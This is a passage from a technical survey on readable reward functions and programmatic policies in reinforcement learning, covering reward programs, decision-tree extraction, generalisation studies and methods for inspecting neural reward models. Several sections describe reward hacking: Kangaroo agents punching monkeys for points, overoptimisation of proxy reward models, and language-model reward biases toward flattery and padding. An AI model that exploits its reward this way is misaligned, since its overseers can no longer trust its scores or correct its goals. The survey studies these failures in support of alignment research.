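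The reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is much shorter and harder to understand. Its inputs have names like `state[0]` and `state[5]`, and nothing in the program explains what they measure. The comments justify each term by whether expert states tend to have negative or positive values for that input. That describes how the expert differs from the learner, but not what the expert is trying to do.

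One comment is also wrong. It announces a strong bonus for negative values of `state[0]`, and the line that follows is:

```
reward += jnp.minimum(0.0, state[0]) * 2.0
```

When `state[0]` is −1, the minimum is −1 and the line adds −2, which is a penalty. Together, the three lines that use this input give −2.5 when it is −1, nothing when it is 0 and −2 when it is 1. The program penalises negative values slightly more than positive ones, the opposite of what the comment says. Agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards still came within 5% of the return from the true reward, so their behaviour gives little hint of the mistake. Someone who read only the comments would also miss it, but anyone who works through the arithmetic can find it quickly.

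### Readable code over learned inputs

Both programs read their inputs from software that provides the state directly. A robot in a real kitchen has only camera images, so a reward program needs another system to turn those images into variables.

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FLORA, a method that learns a reward function written as code from five demonstrations. A person or a detection model marks the gripper, the object and the target in one reference image. A neural network finds the same regions at the start of each new recording, and another tracks points on them in three dimensions. The language model GPT-4.1 splits the task into stages and labels the recordings by stage, matching human labels 84.7% of the time. A language model then writes a program that turns the tracked points into a measure of progress, $\phi$, while a separate algorithm tunes the program's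 thresholds and weights. FLORA favours programs that agree with the stage labels and whose measure of progress rises steadily during a demonstration.

FLORA does not use $\phi$ itself as the reward. Leaving aside an extra term for milestones, the agent receives

$$R'=R+\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s),$$

where $R$ is a yes-or-no signal of success, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $s$ and $s'$ the states before and after a step. With $\gamma=1$, moving from a progress of 0.5 to 0.9 pays 0.4 and moving back costs 0.4, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a term of this form leaves the best policies unchanged. A mistake in the program can therefore slow learning down, but it cannot make a wrong goal optimal. The objective remains $R$, and an inspector who reads the program is checking the guidance and not the goal.

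Xu and colleagues also replaced the program with a transformer, a type of neural network, and trained it on the same tracked points and the same measure of fit. They checked how well each version tracked progress in successful runs, and how well it ranked successful, partly successful and random runs. In both tests, 1 is perfect:

| Version | Progress, usual positions | Ranking, usual positions | Progress, shifted positions | Ranking, shifted positions |
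|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Transformer | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The transformer tracked success better but was worse at recognising failure, and the five demonstrations contained no examples of failure. Because the inputs are identical, this comparison is better evidence for the program form than GRACE's comparison with GAIL. It fits the earlier argument that a restricted class helps when data are scarce, though the difference in ranking was small once objects had moved.

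After 20 minutes of practice with the learned rewards, a real robot arm succeeded in all 20 attempts at opening a box and all 20 at inserting a peg, compared with 8 and 5 for the best neural reward. But the demonstrations have to be varied. In a simulated lever-pulling task, when the demonstrations covered only an eighth of the possible positions, the ranking score stayed at 0.89 in the usual positions but fell from 0.92 to 0.17 in shifted ones. The reward also penalises reversing progress, even when a robot has to pull a jammed peg back out.

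A reader of such a program can check a rule like "the gripper is within 2 centimetres of the handle", but the code doesn't show whether the tracked points are on the handle or whether the tracker has lost them behind the robot's arm. Someone has to test these inputs separately, as with the laptop feature learned from traces.

In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) use reward programs for simulated pool whose inputs are readable in principle. The programs use phrases such as "ball collision", and each phrase refers to detectors that are also short programs, found by a search that penalises length. But the final library combines several weighted detectors for each phrase, so checking one phrase can mean reading several programs. Some candidate detectors had thresholds that made their output nearly constant, and Memery and Subr warn that a high score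 in the search does not guarantee a well-calibrated detector.

Errors in the top layer are easier to see. For the goal of potting the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion, the example program has five clauses. It also requires the cue ball to curve around the black ball before hitting the 9-ball and to stop at a particular spot, neither of which is part of the goal. The reward is the average over the clauses, so a shot that does everything except pot the ball can score 0.8, while a straight shot that pots it cleanly scores at most 0.6.

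### Nobody tested the readers

None of these experiments measured whether people could find errors in a reward program. The 20 participants in Eureka's study compared videos of a humanoid running, and the 100 people recruited by Memery and Subr rated written summaries of simulations. The GRACE and FLORA papers and Zhou and Li's work report no tests with readers. Wang and colleagues found faults by reading generated rewards, but they are specialists who were looking for faults.

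Research on ordinary code suggests that people may struggle to audit reward functions written as code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025), 32 beginners read short Python functions written by a language model and predicted what each would return for given inputs. They succeeded on only 32.5% of the tasks. They struggled with unfamiliar syntax, and some trusted the code too readily. Professional programmers would surely do better, but many of the people whose preferences a reward should capture are not programmers. An audit also involves more than predicting a function's output.

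## Programs as policies: auditing behaviour instead of goals

A readable reward function leaves the policy to a learning algorithm, so an inspector has to work out how a system will act on it. Some researchers make the policy readable instead and leave the goal implicit. For the chasing jet, such a policy might be:

```
if altitude < 60:
    climb
else:
    steer towards the target
```

An auditor can see from the program that the jet climbs at 55 metres, whatever the target does. But the program doesn't show why the threshold is 60. It could be a legal limit or a safety margin above the floor of 50, or it may only reflect the hills where someone recorded the data. An auditor who doesn't know the reason can't tell what the jet should do over higher ground. The five-line reward penalises flying below 50 metres, but it doesn't show when the jet will start to climb.

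### A program that imitates a neural driver

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) looked for programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Searching directly for a program with a high reward works badly, because small changes to a program can change its reward erratically. Their method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), first trains a neural network to drive and then looks for a program that imitates it.

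An engineer supplies a sketch, which here permits if-statements and PID controllers. A PID controller moves a quantity towards a target by reacting to the current gap, the sum of recent gaps and the latest change in the gap. NDPS records the network's sensor readings and actions over a lap, then finds a program that matches those actions as closely as possible when given the same readings. This program will soon drift into situations the network never encountered, such as heading for a wall. NDPS therefore races a lap with the program, computes what the network would have done at each point, and adds these actions to the data. It then tries programs with a similar structure, tunes their numbers and keeps the closest imitation. It repeats these steps until the reward stops improving.

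One resulting program for the accelerator is, in simplified notation:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
accelerate by   3.97 * (target - rpm)
             +  0.01 * (sum of the last five gaps)
             + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

If the engine speed has been steady at 0.40, the program accelerates by 0.16 on the centre line and by 0 elsewhere. An auditor can calculate the acceleration for any readings, but might invent a reason for the lower target, such as caution near the edge of the track. The track position runs from −1 to 1, so the higher target hardly ever applies. On the easier of two tracks, programs without if-statements were only 0.04 seconds slower per lap, so the branch may have had no real purpose there.

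The neural driver needed 54 seconds per lap on that track and the program 62. On the harder track, Aalborg, they needed 110 and 159 seconds. Without the neural teacher, the search found a program that took 127 seconds per lap on the easier track, but none that could finish on the harder one. Without the sketch or the extra laps, it failed on both.

Verma and colleagues also proved two properties of the accelerator program. If the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 between steps. The acceleration always stays between −54.53 and 53.03, but this bound is of little use because the simulator cuts off such extreme values anyway. Neither property shows that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require a model of the car and the track.

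### Extracting a tree and proving that it never loses

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) wanted policies simple enough for such proofs. Their algorithm, VIPER, also trains a student to imitate a neural teacher and records the action the teacher would take in situations the student reaches, but its student is a decision tree with an action at each leaf.

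VIPER also takes into account how much each decision matters. The teacher's *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the teacher afterwards, and $V(s)$ is the value of following the teacher from the start. VIPER samples each state in proportion to

$$V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

the loss from the worst possible action there. Suppose that a cart balancing a pole can expect 200 points. If the pole is upright, the worst action costs 1 point, and if it is about to fall, the worst action costs 195. VIPER then samples the second state 195 times as often, and the CART algorithm builds a tree from the sample.

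Bastani and colleagues use an example to show why counting a student's disagreements with its teacher is not enough to judge the student. In a long corridor, the best prize is behind a side door near the left end, and a slightly smaller prize is at the right end. The teacher walks left and goes through the door. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the door but gets nothing, while one that always walks right gets nearly the full reward despite disagreeing almost everywhere.

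| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong, with object positions as input | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

An earlier imitation algorithm, DAgger, needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong.

The toy version of Pong has a single paddle at the bottom of the screen, and the player loses if the ball gets past it. To prove that the tree never loses, Bastani and colleagues showed that a ball falling from the upper half of the screen is always on its way back up within 40 steps. It then bounces off the top, and the same argument applies to the next fall. Within each region of the state space, the ball and the paddle follow linear equations, so the claim can be written as one large logical formula. A solver then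 searches for a starting position that violates it.

The solver found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. The neural teacher didn't make this mistake, though nobody could rule out others. The researchers found the faulty region, added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there, and ran the solver again. This time it proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem.

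For the cart-pole tree, they used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. For Atari Pong, they had no model of the game, so they could only measure how far the inputs can shift before the tree changes its action. Each measurement took less than three seconds. For a comparable neural network, a specialised tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on each of four states and timed out after an hour on a fifth.

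Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that the cart-pole policy is stable, meaning that the system settles down at its goal. Neither the tree nor its teacher was stable. Both still had perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. To get a provably stable tree, they had to replace the teacher with a classical controller designed for stability. They found this flaw because they thought to check for stability.

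### Two gaps that add up

An extracted program can fail because it imitates its teacher badly or because the teacher was bad to begin with. If $V^*(\pi)$ is how well policy $\pi$ does on the intended objective, the program's regret is

$$V^*(\text{best})-V^*(\text{program})=\underbrace{V^*(\text{best})-V^*(\text{teacher})}_{\text{teacher's regret}}+\underbrace{V^*(\text{teacher})-V^*(\text{program})}_{\text{loss from imitation}}.$$

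If the best policy scores 100, the teacher 70 and the program 60, the program's regret is 30 + 10 = 40. The teacher may fall 30 points short because of a wrong reward or poor training. An engineer who compares the program with the teacher sees only how well it imitates, and a perfect copy would still have a regret of 30.

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, call the loss from imitation the distillation gap. They trained 25 neural drivers per track and extracted programs with NDPS and trees with VIPER. The table shows median lap times and the share of runs that ended in a crash:

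| Track | Neural teacher | NDPS | VIPER | PROPEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 s, 24% | 108 s, 24% | 84 s, 24% | 94 s, 4% |
| Aalborg | 101 s, 40% | 163 s, 40% | 111 s, 40% | 147 s, 12% |
| Alpine-2 | no median, 92% | no median, 92% | no median, 92% | 257 s, 16% |

The extracted programs and trees were mostly slower than their teachers and crashed exactly as often. PROPEL, the new method, starts from a simple handwritten controller, which took 313 seconds on G-Track but never crashed. It adds a neural correction, improves the correction by reinforcement learning, and finds a program that imitates the teacher formed by the controller and correction together. It then repeats the process from the new program, so the teacher stays close to what a program can express. When the researchers started PROPEL from a neural driver instead, it failed on several tracks.

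An imperfect copy can also improve on its teacher. The NDPS program from 2018 was slower than its teacher but steered much more smoothly. On the easier track, the standard deviation of its steering was 0.13, against 0.60 for the teacher. The program may be the better driver for an owner who cares about comfort, which the reward didn't include.

### The wrong paddle and the wrong prize

Reading a policy can reveal faults that are not in the reward. The reward in Pong is correctly set at 1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) trained agents on named objects and the relations between them, such as the distance between the ball and a paddle, then used VIPER to turn the policies into decision trees. The Pong tree moved its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle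 and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are over 99% correlated.

When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent, the agent played no better than at random. Ordinary neural agents failed in the same way, even though maps of which pixels mattered to them had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles. The researchers then removed the opponent from the first agent's inputs and retrained it, after which it could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

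*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes policies that become incompetent in new situations from policies that competently pursue the wrong goal there. The Pong tree doesn't show which of these happened, because its rule fits both an agent whose goal is to line up with the opponent and one that uses the opponent as a crude way to find the ball.

The game Kangaroo has a fault in its reward. The mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there and punch. This behaviour was plain from their policy, but an auditor had to know the game's purpose to recognise it as a mistake. Delfosse and colleagues took that purpose from the game's documentation. They added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and the retrained agents completed the level. The original teacher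 had learned its objective well, so a tree that copied it more faithfully would have repeated the same mistake more reliably.

### When the environment changes

Ng and Russell preferred learning rewards to copying policies because rewards transfer better, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that even slightly noisier movements can make a policy unusable. For example, in *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write controllers for Flappy Bird, a game about flying through gaps between pipes, and tested them under eight changes to the game. All three controllers coped unmodified with stronger gravity, drag and narrower gaps. In three of the five cases where a controller failed, refitting the numbers in its code fully fixed it. No choice of numbers could cope with reversed gravity, which required a different program, although a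 reward for getting past the pipes would still have been right.

This advantage depends on having the correct reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, a reward learned in one environment may lead to the wrong policy in another, even if the two differ only slightly, because many rewards fit the same demonstrations.

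### Do programs generalise better than networks?

Early results suggested that programs work much better than neural networks in new conditions. In the 2018 experiments, the neural drivers crashed on all four tracks they hadn't trained on, while the NDPS programs finished on all four. When two important sensors failed half the time on the easier track, the network crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976. In the 2019 experiments, the typical PROPEL program finished in 10 of 20 combinations of training track and new track, and the typical network in 2.

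Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined these two papers and two others. They suspected that the programs coped with sharper bends because they drove more slowly, so they made the neural drivers more cautious. The reward at each step was

$$\beta V\cos\theta-|V\sin\theta|-V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the speed, $\theta$ the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ the distance from the centre line. The original experiments used $\beta=1$. Suppose that a car on the centre line slides at a speed of 50 and an angle of 30 degrees. With $\beta=1$ it earns 43.3 − 25 = 18.3, and with $\beta=0.5$ it loses 3.3. Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with $\beta=0.5$:

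| Track | NDPS program | Network, $\beta=1$ | Network, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (all finished) |

The percentages count only networks that had learned to complete their training track, 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. So neural drivers can generalise, but training them was unreliable. The change also shows a limit of auditing rewards, because anyone can read $\beta$ but few people would guess from the formula that it determines whether a car crashes on another track.

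Their second case was Karel, a simulated robot that performs tasks on a grid. A method called LEAPS had learned programs on small grids, and these programs still solved two of five tasks perfectly on 100-by-100 grids. Networks given the whole grid as input scored close to zero on all five. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited input as the programs, which covered only the cells around the robot, and added the robot's last action. On large grids, this network scored perfectly on four of the five tasks, and both it and LEAPS scored close to zero on the fifth. The earlier advantage of programs on these tasks therefore seems to have come largely from restricting the policy's input, which doesn't require a readable policy.

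The third test was to drive out of a tight parking space. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of the 15 networks did, but on average the networks solved 18% of the cases and the programs 16%. The networks had solved 86% in training, so their success rate fell far more than the programs' did when the spaces became tighter.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to generalise better on tasks that require an algorithm with memory, such as a stack or a queue. They propose a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works. FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly improves a program, found breadth-first search after 21 rounds. This standard algorithm keeps a queue of places to explore, and it solved every test maze on 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 grids. A neural network with memory averaged 0.09 and 0.11 out of 1. But the program could look up every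 wall and the goal's position, whereas the proposed task lets the agent sense only the cells around it. If the network could sense only those cells, the comparison has the same flaw that the researchers found in earlier work. The comparison also rests on a single run of FunSearch.

A policy language must also contain the constructs that a task needs. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns programs in a small fixed language, warns that without loops or operators for time, its method may settle on a readable program that performs worse than the best policy. This shortfall is approximation error, because it comes from the limited class of policies that the language can express.

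### Policies written by language models

Language models can write policies in Python, so nobody has to design a special language first. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) points out that earlier methods of this kind left the model to guess numerical values, often with poor results, and adds a separate search for those values. Ahmed and colleagues similarly control simulated robots by having the language model write short formulas for features, such as a rhythm for walking, and using a random search to fit the weights that turn these features into movements. An auditor can read each feature, but every joint's movement is a weighted sum of all the features.

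Their Atari controllers are easier to follow. In Pong, an early program moved the paddle to the ball's current height and scored −8. After seeing a record of the game, the language model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later and made the paddle stop closer to it. The next game ended at +18. A reader can see that this program follows the ball and not the opponent. Writing this program took seven calls to the language model and about 25,000 steps of play. Across six Atari games, the programs beat neural policies trained for 20 million steps on three and lost on the other three. The method keeps the best program because revisions often made the programs worse, with 72% of games scoring below the best so far.

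In *AutoHarness* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote complete policies for 16 one-player text games. The policies averaged a reward of 0.870, while the larger model GPT-5.2-High averaged 0.844 by choosing each move itself. The paper excludes two-player games from this test because a policy for them usually has to reason about the opponent during play.

These methods don't imitate a neural teacher, so they avoid the losses that imitation introduces. But they still select programs by score, so if a language model improved a Kangaroo program this way, selection would favour versions with more punching.

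### Measuring how readable a policy is

Policies need to be short for people to follow them. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER's trees for being too large for a person to work through, even though a computer can list the rules behind any action. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) proves that deeper programs allow better scheduling policies, but limits program depth to four to keep the programs readable. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) finds that some pruning does not reduce reward, but further pruning does.

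Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured readability without human readers. They extracted about 40,000 policies from neural teachers, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, and rewrote them as plain Python with every operation spelled out. They used the time to compute an action as a proxy for the effort of tracing one decision, and the length of the code as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two can differ greatly, since a balanced tree with 128 leaves contains 127 tests but runs only seven of them to choose an action.

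Trees were more readable than networks when measured by computing time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by length. The best compromise between score and readability was a small network in Lunar Lander and a tree in Pong. None of the extracted policies solved Seaquest, a game with 180 input values. Networks that were more readable by these measures were also much faster to verify. Computing time probably makes formulas look easier to read than they are, because a processor multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, while people find multiplying harder.

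*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) has one language model describe a program in words and another rebuild it from the description, then scores the program by how closely the copy matches the original. Deliberately obscured programs scored lower, as they should. But a clear program that does the wrong thing can still get a perfect score.

*ReShap* (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree for the game MsPacman, asked them to work out which action it would choose, and recorded their accuracy, speed and trust. But someone could correctly predict every move of the Pong tree from the heights of the two paddles without asking why it ignores the ball.

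## Neural reward models and inspecting them after training

Most of the readable objectives described so far work only if someone has named the relevant inputs, such as the jet's altitude. A neural reward model can work without such a list because it takes in the image or text itself and learns from people's choices which parts matter.

### What people can recognise but not describe

A letter of condolence can be polite, correct and the right length and still sound cold. Few people could say exactly what is wrong with it, but most could pick the warmer of two letters. A network trained on enough of these choices can learn the difference without anyone describing it. Restricting the hypothesis class to readable rules excludes whatever people cannot put into words, which is the main argument for leaving the class wide.

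Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, point out that developers train reward models on millions of human judgements but calibrate written rubrics against only a small set. They also tested how much of a reward model's behaviour written rubrics can reproduce. Their method, ARGO, trains a language model to write rubrics. A second language model uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers, and the first receives more reward the more closely these comparisons match the reward model's preferences. For a reward model trained on the choices of ordinary users, comparisons made with the final rubrics matched its preferences on about 76% of new pairs. Chance would give 50%, so the rubrics achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance.

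What the rubrics missed may not be valuable. It could be a useful sensitivity to warmth or an unwanted bias toward bulleted lists, and some of the gap may come from the judge misapplying the rubric. Sodhi and colleagues also concede that a single rubric can be too coarse for varied material. Still, a developer who replaced the reward model with the rubric would lose whatever was useful in the missed part, along with the unwanted biases.

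### Overoptimisation

Training may not find the intended objective even if the model class contains it, and a small error on the training data can still mean high regret. When neural reward models fail, the intended reward usually rises at first as a policy optimises the learned reward, then levels off and falls while the learned reward keeps rising. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

To measure it, researchers need to know the intended reward, and people are too slow to rate every answer. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise the result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gold reward first grew with $\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised policy from the original one, then declined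 beyond some value of $K$. One simple way to optimise is to have the language model write $N$ answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The conventional measure of $K$ is then $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, which is 0.64 for 4 answers and 8.0 for 8,192.

The 2023 study found no clean rule for how the gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model, in which the intended rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and carry no information about any others, so the learner can do no better than to pick the best of those $2M$. The best of $n$ such draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the average. A policy that stays close to the original also cannot pick the best answers often enough, which gives a second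 limit. Together,

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p=1$ and $K$ is large, the limit is $3.9\sigma$ with 1,000 comparisons and $5.4\sigma$ with a million. A thousand times as much data therefore raises it by only 38%. Letting $K$ grow much beyond $\ln(pM)$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

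The bound applies to any way of learning from the comparisons, so in this model it would limit a tree as much as a network. But the model assumes that the reward of one answer gives no information about the reward of another, so a learner can beat the bound if its class of reward functions relates them correctly.

In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold reward reached, while a straight line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact form of the curve. The researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, and no people were involved.

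Developers could also collect the answers that exploit a reward model and retrain it on them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that a model retrained this way was about as accurate on test data as the original. When the researchers optimised a policy against it, scores on their outcome benchmark, MindEval, again rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. The policy had found mostly different exploits. The paper's own method therefore looks for exploits during training and penalises each one as it appears.

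Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and still found known problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found new biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in a particular position. Developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, and some of a reward model's preferences may come from that pretraining rather than from the comparisons it is later trained on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found inherited differences in values among ten leading open-weight reward models.

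### Saliency maps and hand-made test cases

An engineer could look for faults in a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. But if the policy does badly, the engineer can't tell whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, therefore inspected the reward itself. They also expect objectives to stay simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. For example, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn the driver will take, but knows the trip will end at the airport.

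In Michaud and colleagues' first test, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid had to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The network received the images before and after each step and learned from the true reward, which was 1 for reaching the block and 0 otherwise. They then drew *saliency maps*, which show how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each pixel. The network depended mainly on the image after the step, which was odd because the agent covers the block when it arrives, so only the earlier image shows where the block was.

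The researchers guessed that the network had learned to output a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible, and they tested this with artificial images. When they erased the goal, the network output almost 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal and placed the agent on the first, the output was almost 0.

The researchers had not expected this error, but it did little harm. In a world with two goals, the network gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less elsewhere, and policies trained on it did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. The network would fail badly in a world with an object that deletes all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

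In the Atari game Seaquest, saliency maps showed that the reward network relied mostly on the score display. When the researchers removed the display, the network's output became much noisier, but a policy trained on that output still did roughly as well. Saliency maps can therefore show what a learned reward depends on, but not whether that dependence will change the trained policy's behaviour.

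### Rewriting a reward in a simpler form

Some differences between rewards cannot matter, and Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, remove them before anyone looks. They use the same fact as FLORA, that adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Their method searches for the function $\Phi$ that makes the reward as simple as possible, for example by minimising its average size:

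$$\min_\Phi\;\mathbb E\,\big|\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\,\big|.$$

Suppose an agent in a corridor gets a reward of 1 for each step towards the exit, −1 for each step away and 2 for the step that reaches it. Ignoring discounting, let $\Phi$ be the distance to the exit. Adding the change in $\Phi$ to each reward subtracts 1 for a step closer and adds 1 for a step away, which leaves 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. The new reward is much easier to read and ranks all policies as the old one did.

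This makes the method more faithful than any of the later tools, because the reader sees an equivalent objective, not an approximate description. On a 10-by-10 grid, the method recovered something close to the original reward even after Jenner and Gleave disguised that reward with a random $\Phi$. But rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons remained hard to read, even on this small grid. Because the method can remove only harmless differences, Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in what the network learned. An inspector could therefore tell that the reward was wrong, but would struggle to identify how it was wrong.

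Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain a learned reward function by showing pairs of short trajectories that start in the same situation, with the average reward for each trajectory. They tested these explanations on a small neural network instead of people, training it on 800 pairs from a simulated rescue in a burning building. The network's predictions for new trajectories had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so it missed much of the objective even with 800 examples.

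### Looking inside the network

A reward model for text usually ends with a weighted sum, $r=w^\top h+b$, where $h$ is the network's final internal representation of the answer. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library based on this formula. In the two models tested, Skywork and ArmoRM, each of the 32 layers has two components that add to $h$, so the reward splits exactly into 64 contributions and a small remainder. The largest contributions are not necessarily the reasons for the score.

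Nadaf also tested this reading by replacing each component's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected one and measuring how much the score changed. For one pair of answers about helpfulness, the last layer of Skywork contributed 5.6 points, more than any other component, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the output of a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.3 points, although its contribution was unremarkable. Later layers can make up for a missing late component but not for information that the first layer fails to pass on.

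The two rankings of the 64 components had an average correlation of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. The correlation would be near 1 if contributions showed which components mattered. The averages come from only three pairs of answers per model, but they are enough reason not to treat the contributions as an explanation. The library's bias tests suggest, for example, that ArmoRM rewards confident wording and Skywork penalises it, but each test uses only one to three pairs, which is too few to establish that there is an error.

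Individual components rarely have a meaning that people can name. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites $h$ as a combination of a few *features* from a very large set, in the hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a refusal. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the reward is approximately

$$r\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)+\text{constant},$$

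so $w^\top d_i$ shows how much the model rewards that feature. The formula is only approximate because the autoencoder loses some information. *SAFER* (2025) uses this technique to find features related to safety in a reward model, then uses those features to corrupt or clean up the preference data. This tests whether the features matter, but the researchers chose in advance what kind of preference to look for.

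There is little evidence yet that sparse autoencoders find errors that nobody suspected. Nadaf's library includes a sparse autoencoder, but Nadaf has not yet run the analysis. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tried to find undesirable features that raise the reward, and had more success with a method that does not use the network's internals.

### Explanations in words, tested by editing

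*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain in a sentence why a reward model preferred one answer to another. It tests each explanation with two edits. Adding the feature named in the explanation to the lower-scored answer should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scored answer should lower that answer's score.

For example, when a user asked why cattle can fly, the explanation was that the better answer replied directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the direct reply to the end of the better answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. He and colleagues use the explanations that pass both tests to train the explainer further. Across three reward models, the results on new pairs were:

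| Source of the explanation | Passes both edits | Fits the higher-scoring answer better |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| RewardExplainer | 38–48% | 82–92% |

If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, an irrelevant explanation would pass both tests 25% of the time. More than half of RewardExplainer's explanations still fail at least one test. The last column reports a weaker test, because a description can fit the better answer without being the reason for its score. For instance, an answer may be both more formal and more accurate, while the reward model may score only accuracy. An inspector who only read the explanations would find most of them convincing.

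From 50 pairs, He and colleagues identified six ways in which answers might gain points without being better, such as padding, grander wording and repeating the user's own details. They did not test whether these biases were new, and padding was already known. They then retrained the reward models on examples that contradict these biases. On a reward-hacking benchmark, one model improved from 70.2% to 78.7%, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations.

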